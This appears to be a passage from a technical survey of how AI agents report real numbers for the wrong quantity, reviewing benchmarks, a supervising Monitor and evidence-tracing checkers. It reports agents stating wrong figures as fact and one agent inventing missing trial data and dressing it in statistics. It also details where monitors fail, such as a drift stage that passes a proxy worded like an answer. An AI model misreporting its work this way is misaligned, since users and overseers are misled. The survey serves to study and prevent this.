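corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ² + γ²),

where σ is the sampling error of the proxy and γ is the spread of the gaps between settings. Collecting more data on the proxy reduces σ but leaves γ unchanged.

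The method was tested on estimates of how many comments were toxic at 25 online publications, and on a set of experiments with slow outcomes. Without the adjustment, the proxy's interval overlapped the interval from the real outcome in 64 and 68 per cent of cases. With it, the figures were 96 and 100 per cent. This is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even when neither contains the true value. The adjusted intervals were also more than twice as wide as the unadjusted ones. No such method can correct for a drastic change unlike any in the past data.

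An agent with no past cases to learn from can still work out the worst case. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to medical trials in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. They score a surrogate by how much it improves predictions of a treatment's effect under the least favourable assumptions their model allows. A score of zero means that ignoring the surrogate would be just as good. For the town, total sales alone are consistent with any average from almost zero to 7,500 kWh, which is too wide a range for most purposes.

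Better evidence narrows the estimate. Suppose the agent finds recent figures for a dozen towns with a similar mix of homes and industry, where households' share of sales runs from 40 to 55 per cent. Multiplying 7,500 kWh by those shares gives 3,000 to 4,125 kWh. In their reporting guideline, Manyara and colleagues recommend that researchers name the surrogate, the outcome it stands for and the evidence that it is valid in that setting. The agent could do the same in its answer: "I could not find electricity sales to households. Total sales were 600 GWh, and in a dozen similar towns households bought 40 to 55 per cent of the total. If that holds here, the average household used roughly 3,000 to 4,100 kWh."

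## Studies of real numbers attached to the wrong quantity

Agents make the same kind of mistake with real documents as in the electricity example. The most detailed evidence comes from NumTrace, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used in October 2026 to test three agents on company filings. They recorded separately whether each number matched its source and whether it measured what the agent claimed.

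### How NumTrace checks a number

The benchmark has 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US securities regulator's public database. Of these, 120 concern ordinary financial statements, 200 concern pay that executives have deferred, and 220 concern the holdings that investment managers report on Form 13F. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For each question, the model wrote up to six search queries, and the harness returned five passages per query. The model then copied out the lines it needed, set up any calculations and wrote a short report with citations. It could not search again after reading the passages.

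A program then applied a value check, a binding check and a support check to every number in the report that it could trace to a filing. The support check tests whether the source is authoritative and up to date, and whether it supports both the number and its claimed meaning.

The value check compares digits and ignores scale, so a figure exactly a thousand times too large passes it but fails the binding check on unit.

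Zhu and colleagues call a number that passes on value but fails on binding a "right number, wrong account" error. Suppose the program checks N numbers. Let Vᵢ be 1 if number i passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for the binding check. The error rate is then

r = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ).

Each term in the sum is 1 only when the number passes the value check but fails the binding check. The rate therefore equals the share of numbers that pass the value check minus the share that pass both.

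The two pass rates alone do not determine r. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical sets of 100 numbers. In each set, 90 numbers pass the value check and 90 pass the binding check. In the first set, the same ten numbers fail both checks, so r is zero. In the second, ten numbers fail only the value check and ten others fail only the binding check, so r is 10 per cent.

### Four wrong answers

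The following errors come from the agents' actual reports.

| Part that is wrong | What the question asked for | What the agent reported | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | Take-Two Interactive shares held by the Point72 group at the end of 2022 | 256, the holding of one member firm | 2,854,645 |
| Concept | ExxonMobil's debt due within one year, at the end of 2024 | $4,892 million, the long-term debt falling due | $4,955 million |
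| Period | the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of its 2026 financial year | $7,832 million, from a first-quarter report | $9,227 million |
| Unit | an amount of deferred pay at JPMorgan | $0.54 million, from a column in dollars read as thousands | $542 |

In the Point72 case, GPT-6 Astra made the 256-share error mentioned earlier. The correct total is the sum of the holdings of three firms in the group. The answer also fails the support check, because the cited row doesn't cover the group as a whole.

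An investor might notice that 256 shares is very few for a large investment group. But no plausibility test would flag the error in GPT-6 Astra's ExxonMobil figure, which left out $63 million of bank loans and so was only 1.3 per cent too low (the error formula with k = 1).

An agent can use the wrong account and still give the right value. Asked for the limit on deferred pay at Apple in its 2022 financial year, one agent took the figure of 50 per cent from the 2024 document, and the limit was the same in both years. Across the three agents, 374 of the "wrong account" errors could be compared with a known correct number, and 37 matched it. A grader who checked only the number would have accepted those 37 answers.

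The category also includes errors other than proxy substitution. One question was about the three largest holdings of Jefferies, a financial group, and how the value of each had changed. DeepSeek's agent overlooked the largest, a fund worth $796.5 million, and calculated the change for Alphabet shares worth $245.3 million. The subtraction was correct, but the program counted the result as a concept error because it was the change in the wrong holding. This looks more like an incomplete search than an agent passing one figure off as another.

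### How common the errors were

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers checked | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| The same errors as a share of all failing numbers | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

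The agents seldom miscopied a number or got a sum wrong. When a number failed any of the three checks, it was usually a real figure for something else. Of the "wrong account" errors, 64 per cent were concept errors, 13 per cent were period errors, and 12 per cent were errors of entity or scope.

Part of this pattern comes from how the errors are defined. If an agent copies its inputs and does the arithmetic correctly but gets a different result from the reference answer, the program records a concept error, not a value error. Without the cases that failed for this reason alone, the shares in the last row fall to 72, 62 and 54 per cent, still more than half for every agent.

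The value check also does not test whether a change is an increase or a decrease. Of 350 numbers that passed it and were reported as an increase or a decrease, 20 had the wrong direction, and the binding check caught all of them.

The rate of "wrong account" errors varied widely with the type of filing. It was between 0.3 and 6.2 per cent on financial statements and deferred pay, but on Form 13F it was 17 to 18 per cent for Claude and GPT and 34 per cent for DeepSeek. In a financial statement, much of what a reader needs to interpret a number appears beside it, whereas Form 13F requires rules that may not appear on the page, such as when the unit changed and which firms count as one group.

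### Totals for groups of funds

The hardest questions asked for the combined holding of an investment manager and the affiliated firms that file part of its holdings. About 91 per cent of the agents' numbers on these questions passed the value check, but the pass rates for binding were 48.5 per cent for Claude, 43.0 per cent for DeepSeek and 41.9 per cent for GPT. The binding pass rates were between 87.8 and 100 per cent when a question asked for one firm's holding on the same form.

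The agents made 172 "wrong account" errors in 310 checked numbers, or 55 per cent. Some 91 per cent of the numbers passed the value check, and subtracting the 55 per cent leaves little more than a third that passed both checks.

In half of the 172 errors, the agent gave one firm's holding as the whole group's. Claude, for example, reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares. The group held 28,526,203, and Claude's figure was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. An answer that is 19 per cent too low is much harder to spot than an answer of 256 shares.

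Even the correct answers may not show that the agents knew how to total a group's holdings. In 24 of the 60 questions, no other member's shares counted in the quarter asked about, so an agent that always reported the filing firm's own holding would have been right.

Because the group questions cover only nine groups, Zhu and colleagues give a wide plausible range for Claude's binding rate, from 29 to 68 per cent. A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the checking program's verdicts, weighted to represent all the numbers, and found about 20 per cent of its binding failures and 5 per cent of its binding passes to be wrong. On group questions the program was too lenient. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled answers that the program had passed on binding, and accepted only one of the 59 it had failed.

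### Whether the agents had the right figure

Some of these errors happened because the search had not found the right passage. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues ran standard queries with the same limit of six searches and five passages. These queries found all the necessary evidence for 57 per cent of the questions, but for only 10 per cent of those about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent that has not found a figure by the time it writes its answer should say so, even if the figure is in the collection and a better search might have found it.

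Claude and GPT declined to answer about 17 to 18 per cent of the items, and DeepSeek declined 3.3 per cent, so DeepSeek's higher error rate may partly reflect its answers to items the others declined. Zhu and colleagues do not rank the agents because the comparison is rough. The program could not check 37 per cent of Claude's numbers, compared with 4 per cent of GPT's.

One small set of questions, about company-wide amounts connected with deferred pay, comes close to testing figures that are missing altogether. An example is the total a firm owes its executives under a plan. The benchmark's rules found no value in the filings for 26 of the 36 amounts. The program checked six numbers from Claude and seven from GPT, and all 13 passed on binding. It checked 17 from DeepSeek, of which seven were real numbers for something else. DeepSeek seems to have given numbers where the other two gave none.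 But some of the 17 may concern amounts that the companies did disclose, and the sample is too small to be conclusive.

Poor searching does not explain all the errors. GPT-6 Astra had a passage that gave the correct ExxonMobil total, but it cited the number on the line directly above, which has a narrower meaning.

An experiment with official statistics suggests that clearer labels can prevent many such errors. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that fetched figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Each of the 30 tasks named the dataset to use. But one dataset can contain several similar measures, so a program can run without an error and still return total population instead of the labour force, or GDP in current prices instead of inflation-adjusted GDP.

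The model tried every task three times under each of four conditions, which gave 90 runs per condition. In the first condition it had only the task, and in the second it also had a card that explained the dataset's codes and units but did not contain the answer. The card raised the share of completely correct answers from 27.8 to 51.1 per cent. The number of runs that failed because the program selected the wrong slice of the data fell from 39 to 4.

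Four of the tasks depended particularly on choosing the right concept. None of the 12 runs on them was correct without the card, and five were correct with it. The other two conditions kept the card and allowed up to three attempts when a program failed to run or produced badly formed output. Eight of the 12 runs were correct when the model saw the error messages, and 11 were correct when it retried without them. These numbers are too small to show that error messages do harm, and over all 30 tasks each of these two conditions had 69 correct runs out of 90. Crashes and wrongly formatted answers also counted as failures, so not every failure involved the wrong quantity.

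Error messages are of little use here because fetching the wrong series doesn't cause an error. Even with the card and the extra attempts, more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. All the figures in Necula's tasks were available, so the card helped the model find the right one. A complete list of codes might also help an agent see that the right figure doesn't exist, but the experiment did not test this.

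### The same wrong answer twice

A language model can also attach a real number to the wrong thing when it answers from memory. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested this with Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. States set different income limits, which official tables express as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Feng asked models with no tools for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The 153 questions were identical apart from the limit and the place.

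Each model answered every question twice, in separate conversations.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer both times | 118 (77%) | 142 (93%) |
| Same answer both times, and wrong | 51 | 62 |
| Same wrong answer, matching another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |

For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT gave 405 per cent, which is New York's limit.

Agreement between the two answers was poor evidence that they were right, since more than 40 per cent of each model's matching answers were wrong. This limits the usefulness of a precaution that Kalai and colleagues tried, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. It would have filtered out the 35 questions on which Claude gave two different answers, but let through the 51 on which it gave the same wrong answer twice.

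The last row of the table depends heavily on the counting method. Counting every wrong answer that matches another state's limit as a substitution raises the totals to 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT. But the 51 places have only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong number will often match some state by chance. Many wrong answers also match an old figure for the right state. Claude gave 41 per cent as the limit for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure and was Oklahoma's own in 2018. Feng checked for such explanations first and counted an answer as another state's value only when none fit. Under the strictest count, the totals fall to 8 and 15.

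A match also does not prove that the model was using the other state's rule. Feng looked for cases where a model gave the correct value for one state and the same value for another, and found no more than chance could explain. The test could use only 35 limits unique to one state, so it might have missed a real effect.

No tool supplied these numbers, so they are recalled figures rather than proxies. They still show why it is risky to infer the cause of an error from the number alone. The 41 per cent for Oklahoma could be the figure for a different place or a different period, and a reader who saw only the answer could not tell which.

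### The right quantity from another file

In the water-chemistry simulations in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, three GPT models often answered from an output file of their own instead of the simulator's official report, which at first looks like proxy substitution. When the harness gave them only an index of the report, they did not open the report in 42 to 60 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in about one run in ten.

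In one problem, the agent had to give the acidity (pH) of a solution after the first step of a reaction. The value was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the agent's own file. Both figures are for the same quantity from the same simulation, with the same entity, concept, period, unit and scope. GPT-5.1 truncated 2.75065 to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The agent replaced the evidence. Its answer would pass a binding check and fail a value check, the reverse of an undisclosed proxy.

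The researchers reran all 11,007 simulations and confirmed where the mistake arose. With the index, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had computed the correct value about as often as with the full report, but gave it as their answer less often. In another test, GPT-5.2 continued from identical simulations, and its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the index in view than with the full report.

Telling the models how to round did not help. GPT-5.2 still chose the cut-off number in 17 of the 25 runs where it could have made that mistake. When the instructions named the official report as the source to trust, models that saw the correct value answered correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

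In a minority of cases, the quantity changed as well. Sometimes the simulation had produced the correct value but the agent never saw it. In most of these cases, the agent skipped the report and answered with a different quantity from its own file, such as the logarithm of a substance's chemical activity. The agent could have found the right figure in the report, so these cases reflect a poor choice of source rather than a response to missing data.

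### When the agent chooses what to measure

Agents that carry out whole research projects have more freedom because they decide what to measure as well as where to look. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 problems from published science. Another agent then examined the 800 resulting projects for 45 kinds of failure, including choosing a measure that doesn't fit the research objective.

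One project concerned the use of digital technology by small and medium-sized British firms. The published study that the graders used as a reference had measured prediction error, or how far a model's predictions fall from the true values. Claude Sonnet 5 instead measured the gap in technology adoption between firms of different sizes, which it reported as 24 percentage points. Fei and colleagues describe the analysis as clean and honest, but it earned almost no credit because it contained no prediction error. On the same problem, GLM-5.2 also built a model of adoption instead of a prediction test. Its report listed five limitations but did not mention that change.

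Neither of these can fairly be called a proxy passed off on a user. The agents received a summary of earlier research and an open question, and Fei and colleagues deliberately withheld the published result. In most of the 100 problems, nobody told the agent which measure the graders had in mind. The graders found a poorly fitting measure in 68.1 per cent of the projects, but that rate does not measure how often agents replace a figure that a user has clearly asked for.

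A substitute measure can also earn the top score, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5 in a project on trade. The model found the source paper and noted that the paper used an index of how specialised a country's exports are, but it calculated China's share of the value added in two industries instead. Its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the paper's.

Two other projects are closer to the problem of a missing figure. In one, GLM-5.2 was estimating argan oil's effect on the climate and needed to know how much energy it takes to press the oil. It searched, found nothing, and used values for rapeseed and coconut instead. It disclosed this among its limitations, but disclosing a proxy does not show that the agent looked hard enough for the real figure. The graders objected because the agent had given up without trying the standard databases for such data.

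The other project combined the results of several trials that measured weight gain. MiniMax-M3 tried to read one of the trials, but its numbers were in images that the tool could not read. The tool replied that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then assumed a typical weight gain for the untreated group, worked out the other values from general descriptions in the text, and ran the usual statistics on them. The results included confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. The agent called the step a "reconstruction", but the intervals made invented inputs look like measured data. This is worse than using a neighbouring figure, because some of the inputs were not based on any measurement.

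### Which results apply to missing figures

| Evidence | Could the agent have obtained the right figure? | Bearing on missing figures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: the ExxonMobil debt | yes, from the next line | by analogy |
| Zhu and colleagues: questions where the search fell short | not by the time it wrote the answer | fairly direct, but the published rates do not separate these cases |
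| Zhu and colleagues: company-wide deferred pay | apparently not, for 26 of 36 amounts | direct, but based on very few answers |
| Necula: official statistics | yes | by analogy |
| Feng: Medicaid limits | no, because the models had no tools | by analogy, since the numbers came from memory |
| *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* | yes, from the unopened report | by analogy, and mostly about the source |
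| Fei and colleagues: technology in small firms | unclear, since nobody asked for it by name | by analogy |
| Fei and colleagues: argan oil and the unreadable trial | not from the sources it found | direct, but only two cases |

There is therefore little direct evidence, and the studies in which the right figure was available may not show how often agents substitute another figure when it is missing. An agent that picks the wrong line when the right one is just below might do worse when there is no right line, but it might also do better, because a missing figure may be easier to notice than a small difference between two labels. Liu and colleagues found that agents abstained fairly reliably when no tool could do a task, and Claude and GPT left most of the company-wide deferred-pay amounts unanswered. The studies with available figures are better evidence of what an agent does after it fails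 to notice a gap, which is to copy a number accurately and cite a real source but get the number's meaning wrong.

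## Checks that compare an answer with its evidence

There are several ways to check an agent's answer against its log of tool calls. The simplest is to search the log for the number, and the most demanding is to work out whether the available data could have produced the requested figure. The table ranks five checks by how much a pass establishes and applies each to the answer of 7,500 kWh per household.

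| Check | Input and procedure | A pass means | Blind spot | Catches the 7,500 kWh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | search all tool outputs for the number | a tool returned this number | real numbers attached to the wrong thing | only by accident |
| Recalculation | repeat the calculation from the logged inputs | the arithmetic is right | wrong inputs or the wrong formula | no |
| Support | compare each sentence with the passage it cites | the passage backs the sentence | true sentences that answer another question | perhaps, if the passage shows that the total includes businesses |
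| Binding | compare the figure's five parts with those in the question | the figure measures what the user asked for | missing or mistaken metadata, and arithmetic errors | yes, on scope |
| Derivability | look for a route from the available data to the requested quantity | the data can yield the figure | routes missing from the system's map, and later mistakes | yes, before any calculation |

A value check tests whether a figure in the answer appears in the evidence or can be recalculated from it. A binding check tests whether the figure measures the right thing. The stricter kind, used here, judges this by the user's question rather than the answer's wording. Weaker checks are still needed, because an agent can find the right figure and copy it incorrectly.

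### Finding the number and repeating the calculation

A presence check is easy to run and exposes many invented figures. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that signs a record of every tool call and stores facts from the result, such as counts, prices and dates. If the tool returned three results and the model claims five, comparing the claim with the record reveals the mismatch. The model also can't validly cite a call it never made, because that call has no record.

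*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, puts the check in the program that displays the answer. The model links each number to an item of structured data, and the program compares the two under a stated rule, such as exact equality or rounding. The program marks the numbers that pass and treats all others as unverified. Harlow's worldwide €48 million, presented as German spending, would probably pass either check.

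A strict presence check is unreliable for calculated figures. It would reject 7,500, which appears in neither the town's sales data nor its household count, but it would also reject the correct 3,500 kWh if an agent had calculated that from household sales. If the agent had used a calculator tool for the division, 7,500 would be in the log and the wrong answer would pass. Recalculating the figure avoids this dependence on how the agent did the arithmetic, but the wrong answer would still pass because the division was correct.

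### The Monitor

Kaynar and colleagues combined several checks in what they call a Monitor, and tested it on the same tasks and tool faults as their unsupervised agents. It consists of some ordinary code and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once a tool error had occurred, the Monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice up to five times per run. It then put the final answer through four stages:

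1. Grounding: code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. Surface: if the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
3. Recompute: for sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the results differ.
4. Drift: a language model judges whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task.

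The recompute stage runs before the grounding stage so that the grounding stage does not reject correct totals. A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an instruction, and the agent may revise it once. An early version simply asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The table shows the results as percentages of runs with a planned fault. The last row covers only the runs with truncated data.

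| Outcome | No Monitor | Code stages only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| Wrong answer, truncated data | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

The Monitor reduced wrong answers without making the agents more likely to give up. This was only partly due to the checks on final answers, because the advice during the run also helped agents find other routes. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6.9 points fewer wrong answers but also 5.7 points fewer correct ones. The recompute stage sometimes rejected a correct answer because it misread what the task required, such as a total converted into another unit.

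The code stages did not help on truncated data. If an agent adds up half the rows, code that adds up the same half gets the same total. The Monitor also stayed inactive in 224 of the 324 truncated runs, because there was no visible error to trigger it.

The drift stage is the only one of the four that tests whether the answer addresses the question. Adding it cut wrong answers from 13.4 to 10.8 per cent overall, and it accounts for all of the improvement on truncated data. But it is a weak defence against an undisclosed proxy. Its instructions state that the numbers have already passed the grounding check and that the model should object only to a change of question. "The average household used 7,500 kWh" appears to answer the user's question. The drift stage would be more likely to catch a reply such as "The town bought 600 GWh", because the wording shows the change.

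### Misattributed numbers in papers written by agents

A presence check would catch most unsupported numbers if most of them were invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether most are, using *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. Most failures were differences between the paper and the work behind it, and signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, were rare.

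The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results and traced 158 of the other 211 to the correct result in the agent's files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files, and some of those came from earlier literature or from calculations the agent hadn't saved.

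By design, the sample included many numbers that were easy to trace. After weighting to correct for this, 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, meaning that they were real values attached to the wrong result. The same weighting suggests that 69 to 77 per cent of all the numbers were traceable, so roughly a fifth to a quarter were misattributed.

In some mistakes, the agent substituted a closely related figure. One agent reported a baseline method's score as its own method's, and another reported the result of a single run as an average over three. Other mistakes involved unrelated quantities. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57 for the resources a quantum computation needs, but the only match was a log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds.

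A presence check accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. The files contained so many numbers that the check also accepted 88 per cent of the values the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

#### Scoring the context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also uses the words around a number. It is ordinary code with no language model. For each number in a paper, it finds the entries in the agent's result files that round to the same value. It then compares C, the set of words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words that label the entry in the file. The score is

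|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score when either set contains many other words, so a long, general label can't score well by overlapping with everything. The score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets, and the best entry must score at least 0.12.

The number must also pass a *decoy test*, which guards against coincidence. The checker replaces it with ten slightly different values and scores each the same way. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original only if it scores higher than every decoy.

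One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under a label for entropy in bits, with a match score of 0.38, and certified the paper's number. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number. A human labeler confirmed that it came from the wrong source.

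#### How well the checker worked

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92 per cent. On papers the researchers set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The researchers fixed the checker's settings before labelling anything, which makes these results more convincing, but they labelled the numbers themselves, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

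The drawback is low coverage. After weighting, the checker certified only 34 per cent of the traceable numbers in the final test and 23 per cent of all results. More than half of the numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "wrong" would be mistaken more often than not. The checker typically missed a traceable number because the same sentence contained several other numbers, which reduced the overlap, or because an unrelated log line scored higher.

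The two tests catch different errors. Context scoring alone raised precision from 77 to 92 per cent. The decoy test did not raise precision further, but it cut the rate at which the checker certified deliberately wrong values from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent. The decoy test would matter more if agents invented numbers more often than they did in these papers.

A language model was a more lenient checker than the code. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised about 95 per cent of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the code accepted seven. Among the numbers not used for tuning, both methods judged 52 to be traceable, and 51 of those were. The researchers suggest using the code to certify the numbers it can and a model to sort the rest for human review.

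The same check certified an average of 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 14 per cent in Claude Opus 5.5's, though only four of Astra's papers were small enough to check. The benchmark's judge had rated Claude's papers highly, possibly because it looked at only a few headline numbers, which Claude reported correctly, while the check covered every number.

A word-based score could still certify a close proxy. Suppose Harlow's accounts give worldwide research spending as 48.2 million, and an agent writes that Harlow spent €48.2 million on research in Germany. The checker skips whole numbers, but it would examine this one. If the words around the claim are "Harlow", "spent", "research" and "Germany", and the label reads "Harlow research spending worldwide", they share two of six distinct words. The score is 2/(√6 × √4), or 0.41, more than three times the threshold. If no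 decoy matches anything in the file, the checker certifies the number. Proxies share most of their description with the requested quantity, but a single differing word can change which quantity is meant.

### Records that link each claim to its evidence

The checker had to guess which entry each number came from. This guess is unnecessary if the agent records its sources as it works, as three recent systems do in different ways.

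In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to analyse data while building a graph of its evidence. When the model runs code, the system automatically records which variables went into each result. The model then uses the command "bind" to attach a plain-language description to a result, and "infer" to draw a conclusion from earlier statements. Anyone can follow the links from a final claim back to the raw data.

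The researchers measured the benefit by splitting each answer into separate claims and counting how many they could recover from the evidence each system exposed. The share was 87.6 per cent for VeriGraph and 78.5 per cent for the best ordinary agent. VeriGraph was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model.

The "bind" command requires the variable to exist, but nothing in the running system tests whether its description is true. Jin and colleagues state that the check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". An agent could divide total sales by the number of households, bind the result to "average household consumption", and have a complete chain of evidence for a wrong answer. A reviewer could at least use the chain to find where the agent used total sales. In one experiment, removing part of the model's training raised the share of recoverable claims even higher, to 95.0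 per cent, but lowered the overall task score from 73.7 to 37.8.

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) check whether evidence supports each sentence of an answer. Their agent answers questions about images and must attach to each sentence a record of the tool call, the piece of evidence, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or infers from that evidence. They then verify that the record has the right format, the cited call took place, the evidence is genuine, and it supports the sentence in the way recorded. During training, the model receives a reward only if its answer is correct and every record passes.

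This training raised the share of correct answers from 73.6 to 78.2 per cent and the rate of traceable records from 77.5 to 93.6 per cent. The final model made 3,486 tool calls on the test set, while a model trained to use tools without keeping records made 4,949. The records therefore seem to help the agent as well as the people who read them. However, language models judged much of the evidence both when the researchers built the dataset and when they graded the results, so an error that these models consistently miss could go undetected at both stages.

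To build its dataset, TRACER also removed each cited piece of evidence in turn and discarded the record if the answer and its sources stayed the same. This is a good way to find citations that don't affect the answer. It would not flag the household electricity answer, which does depend on the sales total. In TRACER's terms that answer is an inference, and whether it passed would depend on whether the judge noticed that the total also covers businesses.

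Nduma, Park and Walsh (2025), in *Crystalyse*, describe a materials-design agent that records each property's value, unit, source tool and time, with a code that identifies the original output. A "render gate" is meant to stop the agent from displaying any property without such a record. They credit this enforcement with eliminating invented properties and report that the agent's pass rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 57 to 86 per cent.

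The evidence for the gate is much weaker than that suggests. According to the paper's methods section, the gate only logged violations and did not block them, so although the agent may have invented no properties, the gate can't have been the reason. In one set of eight test scenarios, it raised eight flags, all of them false alarms, with causes such as a zero written as "+0". The rise to 86 per cent came from rewriting the agent's instructions over four versions, and the 28 prompts also covered safety, sustainability and impossible requests.

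Crystalyse also can't yet trace a calculated value to its inputs, so it flags legitimate results such as a battery voltage derived from tool outputs. Its records have no separate fields for entity, concept, period or scope, so a gate that did block unrecorded values would still let through a recorded value for the wrong quantity.

Better record-keeping can also prevent mix-ups between records. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a citation and a log can each be valid yet belong to different claims. Their system links each claim to its source and the steps of the run, and it detected 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate swaps. But an agent that chooses a proxy doesn't swap any records afterwards, so its claim, source and log match each other while describing the wrong quantity.

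### Testing whether the figure can be derived

A derivability check works backwards from the requested quantity to the figures needed to calculate it. To calculate average household electricity use, an agent needs household sales and the number of households. It could look up household sales, subtract sales to other customers from total sales, or multiply total sales by the households' share. The tools in the example provide only total sales and the number of households, so each method needs a figure that is missing. If the tools also provided sales to businesses (320 GWh), the agent could subtract them from the total to get household sales of 280 GWh, then divide by the number of households and report the correct average of 3,500 kWh.

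*ClaimReceipt* (2026) applies a similar standard to evaluations of AI agents. It tests whether the evidence uniquely determines a claim, which is stricter than checking that the reported number appears in the records. Records of final outcomes determined none of the 12 claims, even when combined with full transcripts. A more detailed record of each transaction determined six. The 7,500 kWh figure fails this test because the town's two figures are consistent with many different household averages.

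*OSGR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from archives of satellite and climate data. Users ask about things like drought, which no satellite measures directly, so the system automatically searches for a route from the requested quantity to data that can be used to estimate it. The researchers first had a language model read scientific documents and build a graph of which quantities can be estimated from which others. One route leads from drought to a dryness index, and from there to land temperature and vegetation measurements. The system keeps a route only if it ends in a type of data that the archive holds.

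The system then checks whether the archive has that data for the right place and time, at a suitable resolution. On average, a question had 5.1 possible routes, and 1.3 sets of usable data remained after this check. Yu and colleagues ran the system on 248 expert-written questions using GPT-4o, with and without each part.

| Measure | Full system | Without the check against the archive | Without the graph |
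|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.7 | 53.2 | 43.9 |
| Coverage of the experts' steps | 70.6 | 73.4 | 46.2 |
| Right time | 78.2 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| Right place | 84.6 | 59.4 | 80.6 |

Without the check against the archive, the system's plans covered slightly more of the experts' steps, but its answers became much less accurate. A scientifically sound plan can still need data that nobody collected for the region or month in question. An agent risks the same mistake if it relies on general knowledge to judge whether it can derive a figure, without checking what data its tools hold.

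This is evidence that the check helps a system choose the right data. The published measures do not include abstention, so they do not show whether the check makes a system abstain, and a question with no usable data could still lead to a bad answer. The system was still wrong on more than a third of the questions. Of those errors, 41 per cent came from faulty data or calculations, 27 per cent from choosing the wrong set of data, and the rest from mismatches of time and place.

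A derivability check also depends on the quality of its graph. The researchers prove that their two steps lose no valid set of data, but the proof assumes that the graph contains every valid relation. If a relation is missing, the system will treat an answerable question as unanswerable. The graph can also be too permissive for some users, because many of its links mean "can be estimated from". A dryness index, for example, is itself a proxy for drought, though a documented one, so the system still needs to disclose its method when an answer passes the check.

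### A minimal binding check

Few agents have a map of everything that can be derived in their field, but many could compare the five parts of a quantity. The following pseudocode is an illustration, and no study cited here has tested it. The harness runs the code, so the model can't skip a step.

```
PARTS = [entity, concept, period, unit, scope]

# 1. Before retrieval: write down what the answer needs.
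needed = list_quantities(question)   # one record per quantity,
                                     # each with all five parts
if a part is unclear and would change the answer:
    ask the user, then stop

# 2. Retrieve, and read the same parts from the metadata.
problems = []
for want in needed:
    result = call_tools(want)
    if result is an error or is empty:
        add (want, "not found") to problems
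        continue
    have = read_metadata(result)     # absent parts are UNKNOWN

    # 3. Compare, after converting compatible units.
    for part in PARTS:
        if have[part] is UNKNOWN:
            add (want, part, "unknown") to problems
        else if not equivalent(want[part], have[part]):
            add (want, part, "mismatch") to problems

# 4. Decide what the agent may report.
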